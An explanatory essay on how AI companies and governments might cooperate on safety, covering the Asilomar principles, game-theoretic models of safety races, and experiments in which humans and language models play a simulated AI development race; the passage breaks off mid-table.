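# Cooperation, Trust and Transparency Among AI Researchers, Companies and Governments

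## What does the principle say, and why is it harder outside research labs?

Competing organisations develop most artificial intelligence (AI). Companies compete for customers and scarce staff, universities for credit, and governments for economic and military advantage. They also share some risks, since a badly tested system can hurt people who never chose to use it. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how laws, norms and institutions shape the technology, therefore ask how far competitors can work together on safety and how open they should be with one another about their work.

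In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference at Asilomar in California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, revised it after surveying the people due to attend, had small groups debate it at the conference and then polled everyone on each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants.

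The fourth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Research Culture", calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among the people who study and build AI. It doesn't specify who should foster this culture. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", is narrower: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

Neither principle is binding. Signatories take on no duty to report anything and face no inspection or penalty. The list has 5,720 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk among the signatories. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in August 2018, but the institute's announcement acknowledged that they establish no enforceable policies or regulations. According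 to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), a nearly identical resolution passed the state Assembly in 2023 by 74 votes to none and then failed in the Senate. Its failure made little practical difference because the resolution would not have made the principles enforceable.

### The 2017 interviews

Ariel Conn of the institute asked several researchers and ethicists what they thought of the principles. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), published that July, reports their answers on principle 4. They all agreed with it, and the doubts were about who would follow it.

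Susan Craw, a professor of AI at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, expected the principle to work better in universities than in industry, where firms depend on competitive advantage. She was more pessimistic about principle 5. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) quotes her view that it is hard to cooperate while racing for a product, and hard to police that principle except through people's own acceptance of it.

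The philosopher Susan Schneider also worried about governments. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), she suggested that regulatory agencies could deal with holdouts at home, but she saw no good international equivalent. Global bans are difficult to enforce, and secrecy is often key to the success of weapons and strategic programmes. Governments also make the laws themselves, so no lawmaker can compel them as one could compel the companies Craw discusses.

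Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, doubted that there was a single AI community that could have a culture. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that architects and lawyers can have professional codes of ethics because they have required training and licences, while anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was more optimistic. He pointed to lively conferences, joint projects between universities and industry, bloggers who criticised bad practice, and company labs that published openly. He argued that skilled researchers were in such demand that they could bargain with employers over openness and choice of project as well as salary.

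Lin and Avin disagree less than they seem to, because people can share habits without a professional body that could expel offenders. But those habits would then depend on the researchers' bargaining power, and would weaken if that power did.

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement, wanted norms for AI in place before anyone had a strong selfish interest in breaking them. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), he borrowed John Rawls and John Harsanyi's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair outcome is one people would choose without knowing which position they would occupy in it. Nobody in 2017 knew which company or country would first hold very powerful AI, so most people could comfortably agree that it should serve everyone, but whoever ended up holding it might feel differently.

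I̶t̶ may already have been late for that.

Two weeks after the interview appeared, Conn's article on racing quoted Musk as saying that AI companies more or less have to race, because a competitor that races will crush a company that does not.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, Craw imagined an arms race over superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). She hoped that the well-behaved countries and organisations would keep up because there are more of them and they can share more. That works only if sharing speeds them up more than it speeds up a rival that reads their work without publishing its own.

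### What there is to be open about

John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked principle 4 but wanted to know what a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency was. Conn noticed that the wording does not separate cooperation on safety from cooperation on development. "Transparency" is ambiguous even within the list. Craw took it to mean that AI systems should be able to explain their recommendations, and principle 7, "Failure Transparency", is also about systems. Under that principle, if a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why.

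Applied to organisations, the word covers at least five things that others might see:

- findings, meaning results, methods and code;
- capabilities, or what the organisation's systems can do, including systems it has not released;
- safety practice: which tests it runs, what it spends on them, and what result would make it delay a release;
- incidents, such as accidents, security breaches and near misses;
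- plans, including how fast it means to go and what would make it stop.

A company may also be more open with some audiences than with others. It might tell a regulator about an incident but not the public, or show rivals its test methods but not the results. Openness about one kind of information is also poor evidence of openness about another. A lab could publish all its papers and still leave competitors unsure whether it tested its products properly. The publishing that Avin praised concerned findings. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that transparency helps companies cooperate, but they mean transparency about intentions and actions, which is closer to plans and safety practice.

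### Why scientists publish and companies hold back

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) is the classic account of openness in science. It describes a bargain in which scientists give their findings to the community and keep only a claim to recognition and esteem. The bargain holds because credit goes to whoever is first, and scientists can establish that they were first only by making the result public.

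Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrast this with technologists, who seek rents, the income that private parties draw from discoveries and inventions. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1997), in *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, say that scientists treat knowledge as a public good, while technologists treat it as a private good protected by patents and copyrights. A company can earn very little from a discovery that everybody has, even if the discovery makes a scientist's reputation.

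David, in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, dates open science to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when it broke with an older ethos of secrecy, and he looks for the cause in patronage and the importance of reputation. Universities still do not always practise it. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of academic scientists, attributes the growth of secrecy among them to commercial ties combined with scientific competition. Scientists compete to announce a result first, so one who is close to a result has good reason to keep quiet until it is ready. Craw is right that universities and industry differ, but the difference is one of degree.

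Openness can hurt a company in different ways, depending on what it discloses. If it publishes its findings, followers can free-ride on its research, which Askell and colleagues count among the advantages of entering a market late. News of an incident can bring lawsuits and damage its reputation, and rivals can use its plans to decide where to speed up their own work. A careful company has a reason to disclose its safety practices, since it should want customers to know that it is careful. That reason is weaker because customers can seldom judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot confidently pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm from an unsafe system may also fall on people who are not customers. Governments also face the problem Schneider describes, that an adversary can prepare against a capability it knows about.

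Some openness does bring benefits, and Conn mentions common standards, shared safety practices and less duplicated work. Whether these benefits outweigh the losses often depends on what rivals do.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. For example, two companies, A and B, might each be deciding how much to spend on safety. Askell and colleagues say a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete hard on everything else.

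The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard letters for the payoffs. Each company gets R, the reward, when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. If only one defects, it gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The illustrative numbers below represent how much a company values each outcome, counting both profit and the risk of disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

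In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, R than P, and P than S:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. If player B cooperates, player A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

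Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither company gains by changing its own choice alone. If both companies have cut their safety budgets, one that restored its budget alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either company could go from 3 to 5 by cutting its safety budget.

A and B therefore both cut their safety spending, so neither gets ahead, and both build riskier systems than they would have liked. Trust, the probability that one company assigns to the other cooperating, makes no difference here, because A would do better by cutting even if it were certain that B would be careful. In a single round, the solution is to change the payoffs. If a regulator imposed a fine worth 3 points on any company that cut its precautions, defecting alone would bring 2 instead of 5, mutual defection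 would bring −2, and caution would be the better choice whatever the other company did. This is Schneider's domestic case, but abroad nobody can reliably collect the fine.

A stag hunt differs in one important respect, which is that R is now greater than T:

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can hunt hare alone. If both companies cooperate, one that cut its precautions would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a company that became careful alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. In a third, unstable equilibrium, each company chooses at random and cooperates two times in three. The same two companies, with the same preferences,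 could therefore end up with either full or reduced safety budgets.

Which they choose depends on trust. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A can expect 4p from cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from defecting. Cooperating is better only when 4p > p + 2, that is, when p is above two thirds. A company with no idea what its rival will do might put p at one half. It would then expect 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it would defect. Game theorists call mutual defection the "risk-dominant" equilibrium when T + P exceeds R + S, as it does here (5 against 4).

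More companies make this harder. Suppose there are five, one defector is enough to spoil cooperation for the rest, and A judges each of its four rivals separately. To be two-thirds confident that all four will cooperate, A needs to be about 90 percent confident in each.

In a stag hunt, openness about safety practice or plans can change what a company does. Evidence that raises A's trust in B from 0.5 to 0.8 makes it worthwhile for A to keep its precautions. Evidence that B is skipping precautions gives A a reason to drop its own.

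Both tables simplify a good deal. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to varying degrees, that a company may defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of its actions, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether anyone has broken an agreement. They also think that single-round games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, since companies meet again and can respond to each other's behaviour. An experiment from 1950 supports this. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round.

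It is hard to tell from the outside whether two companies cutting corners on safety are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Greene said that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. That describes a prisoner's dilemma, where T is greater than R. Greene's "only" is too strong, because in a stag hunt a company may cut its precautions out of fear alone, although it would rather that everyone kept them. Musk's remark about being crushed is about S being worse than P, which is true in both games. Good evidence about each other may be enough for companies that cut corners out of fear, but companies tempted by a larger share of the benefits need different payoffs.

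## When does it pay a company to cooperate with its rivals?

Even a company with no rivals has some reason to build safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators can impose fines. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that these pressures are weaker for AI companies than for most others, and that competition can weaken them further. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit, not because they think this is true but because it is close to a worst case.

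Customers who can't judge an AI system's safety could wait to see which systems fail, but then somebody has to suffer the failures, and some of the damage may be permanent. The developer may not know how safe the system is either. Neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety without realizing it.

The threat of lawsuits also gives companies too little reason to prevent some harms. If AI makes people trust online sources less, the harm is spread so widely that it is hard to hold any one company liable. A disaster could also cost more than a company and its insurers can pay, and the company has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that point. Little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019. Askell and colleagues thought that good rules would help but would be hard to write, because regulators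 would need to understand the technology in detail and companies could move to another country.

Safety work takes time as well as money, and time matters more if the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage. That company may be able to keep its methods secret, sign up customers who find it inconvenient to leave, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, so they have a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also gain from being early to market, but Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid this kind of race because regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive.

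The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that there may not be one. A company that enters later knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow, and some research on business strategy suggests that late entrants often do better. AI development may also be a race with no end. Companies that are close together would still have a reason to cut corners, but a company that is far ahead would have less to gain from it. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, where being first is at least moderately valuable.

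### Five factors and four strategies

In those scenarios, five factors make a company more likely to keep up its safety work: trust (p) and the payoffs when both companies cooperate (R), when it cooperates alone (S), when it defects alone (T) and when both defect (P). Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers.

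| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies reveal how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to discuss their methods |
| Low exposure | S rises | Electronics makers that use lead solder can't sell in the EU, so makers that gave it up lose little to them |
| Low advantage | T falls | A non-standard USB connector doesn't fit most devices |
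| Shared downside | P falls | One nuclear accident damages the whole industry |

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues compare it with Responsible Care, a similar but less well-regarded programme in the US chemical industry. They suggest the nuclear institute may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If so, the institute is only partly an example of companies cooperating on their own.

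Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies:

- Correct false beliefs, for example that companies can safely ignore security risks, or that their interests conflict more than they really do.
- Work together on research that everyone needs, such as datasets for safety research and ways to verify what a system can do, as far as competition law allows.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for instance by explaining decisions about releases or letting visitors into the lab.
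- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. One suggested reward is early access to the newest computing hardware.

They don't recommend complete openness, because some information would help people misuse AI systems. They prefer companies to open up gradually and in turn, so that no company would gain much by backing out at any one step.

Better beliefs and more openness mainly affect p, how likely a company thinks its rival is to cooperate. Joint research can make precautions cheaper, and rewards and penalties change the payoffs directly. These last two measures matter more in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

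### How much trust is enough?

The two-thirds threshold in the earlier stag hunt comes from a general rule. Company A can expect pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating with company B and pT + (1 − p)P from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what A loses by defecting against a careful rival, and P − S is what it loses by being careful alone. Both are positive in a stag hunt, so

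p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the earlier payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), this comes to 2/(1 + 2). Changing one payoff at a time moves this threshold:

| Change | By 1 point | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| R rises | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| T falls | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| S rises | 1/2 | 0 |
| P falls | 1/2 | 0 |

With these numbers, a one-point change has the same effect whichever payoff it applies to, but a two-point change doesn't. If S rises to 2, a company loses nothing by being careful alone, so it doesn't need to trust anyone. Raising R never removes the need for trust entirely. Even if mutual cooperation were worth 10 points, A would need p to be at least 22 percent. This is an argument for rules like the EU's on solder, which protect careful companies from careless ones. Raising T from 3 to 3.5 pushes the threshold up to 80 percent. Once T is above 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma,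 and A does better by being careless even if it is certain that B will be careful.

Payoffs also affect trust. If company A learns that company B now has more to gain from cooperating, A should think B more likely to cooperate. B can reason in the same way about A, so trust can build on itself, and so can distrust.

Askell and colleagues mention an exception in their footnotes. Suppose two careless companies would probably cause a disaster that ruined them both. P might then be lower than S, so a company would rather be careful alone than be careless too. If T is still higher than R, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. A then has more reason to cut corners the more it trusts B to be careful.

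### When companies meet again

Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and each threatens to defect forever if the other defects once. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point in the next round is worth now. It is lower if a company is impatient or if there may not be a next round.

If A keeps cooperating, it gets R in every round, which is worth

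R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If A defects, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

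Patience makes cooperation possible, but doesn't guarantee it. If A expects B to defect in every round, A should do the same. Suppose each company chooses either to defect in every round or to cooperate until the other defects. At δ = 0.8, two cooperators get a total of 15 each, and two defectors get 5 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 4 and the defector 9. These are stag hunt payoffs, and the earlier formula gives a trust threshold of 1/7. At δ = 0.6, the threshold is 1/2. Askell and colleagues also note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt.

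The threat of punishment stops working if both companies know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a company for defecting in the last round, so both defect. Since they will both defect then, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. People don't always reason this way, as Flood and Dresher's players showed in 1950. Still, a company that expects to reach a decisive AI breakthrough next year has less reason to worry about what its rivals will do afterwards. Askell and colleagues say that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round.

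Cooperation is harder to sustain in a race where the winner takes everything. If defecting alone brought 50 points instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. If the winner could put its rival out of business, no value of δ would be high enough, because the rival could not retaliate. Slow detection also helps a defector, which can collect T for several rounds before its rival responds. A company that punishes forever may end a good arrangement over a misunderstanding, so some forgiveness can be worthwhile.

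The danger itself can also hold companies back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety improves at a steady rate, slower than top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, where the leader stops when it gets too far ahead of safety. For risks in between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.

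This result is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, since it holds even when the firms care only about profit and no government steps in. Faster safety progress and more patience both favour pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### How people played an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1.0 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each player got 1 point if both chose safe development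 and 2 points if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there was a 20 percent chance that it would end, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had played unsafe might then lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had played unsafe in every round, and half that if the winner had played unsafe half the time. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

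Fernández Domingos and Han calculated players' expected payoffs if they always made safe choices or always made unsafe ones. The trust threshold in the table follows from those payoffs, and the last column gives the average share of unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | R | S | T | P | Trust needed to play safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | No amount is enough | 64% |
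| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% | 56% |

At 10 percent, the players are better off if both play unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60 percent, they are in a stag hunt with nearly the same threshold as the one above. At 90 percent, a player should play safe even if there is only a slight chance that the other will. But people played unsafe just as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent.

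Some unsafe play makes sense even when the risk is set at 90 percent. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. But this can't explain why people chose unsafe more than half the time, because a winner who did so in five of the nine rounds had a 50 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

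Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who liked gambles would play differently from people who didn't. Neither prediction held up. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it played unsafe somewhat more often.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which players reward cooperation and punish defection, but players may instead have feared losing the race. The pattern is also only an association, because each player's moves depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

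The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made unsafe moves more often only when both players had just played safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After a player had made an unsafe move, those who were behind tended to make unsafe moves less often.

The players could always see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk, but they couldn't talk or make promises. Not knowing what their rival had done therefore can't explain why they took so many risks, though they still didn't know what the rival would do next.

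### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 trajectories from each model, each recording one player's moves and positions in a race, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

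The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent at the lowest level to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 followed the payoffs in the table much more closely than the human players did, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

When Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive was very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. We therefore can't conclude that some models are naturally more cautious than others. Among the human players, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. The models may also have misunderstood the game. The researchers tested this on a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled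 the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. More capable models might do much better. Still, if a company used a language model to advise it on how to treat a competitor, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model.

### Promises with penalties

The players in these experiments couldn't make agreements, so the evidence on promises comes from simulations. The experiment is based on a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues built in *To regulate or not* (2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread.

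Suppose the prize for winning is much larger than anything the players earn along the way. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, but each loses everything with probability q. If everyone is unsafe, they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − q. They would all do better playing safe if s(1 − q) is less than 1, which means q is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player also beats every safe one to the prize, so safe play spreads only when q is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When q is between them, everyone would do better if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and safe play does better.

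*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) then lets players promise to be safe. A promise counts only if both players make it. If a player breaks the promise, either the other player or an outside institution can punish them by slowing them down. A player who never promised is free to be unsafe.

The simulation has five strategies. Some players promise and keep their word, and some of these also punish cheats. Others promise and cheat. The rest make no promise and are either always safe or always unsafe. When the risk was low, the always unsafe players took over. When the risk was in the lower part of the range between 0.33 and 0.78, the most successful players promised, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most players were safe without promising anything.

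The successful promisers played unsafe if the other player refused to promise, so an openly unsafe rival couldn't get ahead of them. In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, they had low exposure, because only a player who made the promise and then broke it could exploit them.

The results depended heavily on how much speed a punisher gave up. In one version, it gave up 0.3 to take 1 off the cheat's speed. When it had to give up 1, the whole speed of a safe player, cheats began to appear. Few companies would stop their own work to punish a competitor. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, and they found similar results when an institution did the punishing and the players gave up nothing.

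They argue that promises are better than punishing all unsafe development, because a general penalty would also discourage worthwhile risk-taking. In the model, risk-taking is worthwhile when the risk is below 0.33. But the model includes benefits and losses only for the companies in the race. Including people outside the race would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot, and Askell and colleagues expect markets and lawsuits to protect those people badly.

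The simulation also assumes that players always find out when another player has broken a promise, but real companies may not be able to. The human experiment also leaves out harm to others, regulation, reputation and uncertainty about what rivals can do.

The participants in that experiment also knew the exact maximum risk, whereas AI companies have to guess theirs and may disagree. If one company put the maximum risk at 10 percent and its competitor put it at 90, the first would expect the payoffs in the top row of the table and the second would expect those in the bottom row. The first would race even if it were certain the other would be careful.

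## Does knowing more about rivals make an AI race safer?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, both players could always see who was ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether this made them more careful, because no group played without the information. Companies and governments know much less about their rivals, and a wrong guess can keep a race going. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Knowing more about each other sometimes leads rivals to take fewer risks, but in some models of a race it makes a disaster more likely.

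### When the most capable team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

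A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

The value of μ, the highest possible capability, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. Giving up all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, which would often change the winner if capabilities ranged from 0 to 1, but rarely if they ranged from 0 to 10.

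Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

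s = μ / (en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks. They will probably lose, and their carelessness costs them something only if they win.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the best two teams. The best team always wins, but it can't be so careful that the second team would want to overtake it. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

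s = Δ / e,

or 1 if the gap is larger than e. Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all.

With two teams, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The 33 percent risk arises when e = 1 and a team of capability x chooses safety s = x/2. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and disaster follows one time in three. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes full precautions only when it is at least 1 point ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and the overall risk rises to 42 percent.

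In the bottom row, public information is safer than private. The public figure stays at 42 percent because with two teams it depends only on the ratio of e to μ, which is the same in both rows. The private figure rises because the teams' scores are closer together. At e = 0.5, a team's score in equilibrium is a third of its capability, so a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 overtakes any rival up to 0.3 points more capable. At e = 1, the same cut overtakes only rivals up to 0.2 points more capable. So a team that doesn't know its rival's capability has more reason to make the cut at e = 0.5.

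Secrecy has a clearer advantage when skill matters a great deal. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk of disaster is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information. This is because disaster is likely under private information only if both teams are weak, while under public information they need only be close in skill, which is more common.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 60 percent if nobody knows anything and 67 percent whether teams know only their own skill or everyone's, so disclosure makes almost no difference. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used a later model and similarly found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When skill matters a lot and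 teams know only their own, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model, but companies can't choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state, since researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that tests its models today knows a good deal about its own capability and can choose only how much of that to tell others.

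The model also leaves out an important benefit of openness. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach if the teams need them. They also suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or merging projects. A large enough drop in enmity could reverse the result. In the top row of the table, going from private to public information raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. But if the same openness lowered enmity from 1 to 0.75, the risk would return to 33 percent.

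### When luck matters

The most capable team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added luck to the model. They had two states in mind, competing to build a powerful military technology such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety, but the state with the higher score is now only more likely to win. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

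1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5, 88 percent at m = 20 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Races are usually more dangerous when cutting corners does more to improve a state's chances of winning, because states then have more reason to do it. Disclosure can raise or lower the risk. If two rival states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the weaker one can't catch up and the stronger one can be careful and still win. If they learn that they are close, both have reason to take more risks, because each can win by being slightly more reckless than the other.

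Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. At e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is riskier when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. At m = 6, luck already matters little when one side is well ahead, since a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. So in this example, openness is safer except in quite decisive races. Even in those races, openness may add little risk. In the limit where luck disappears, the formulas from the earlier model give a risk of about 49 percent for both private and public information.

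Luck reduces the danger more when states' capabilities are public. Most of the danger then comes from evenly matched states, which cut their precautions because a tiny lead is decisive. They quickly become more careful once luck means a tiny lead no longer decides the race. When capabilities are private, more of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind. A little luck changes their chances less, so they change their behaviour more slowly.

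Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Space race: high risk |
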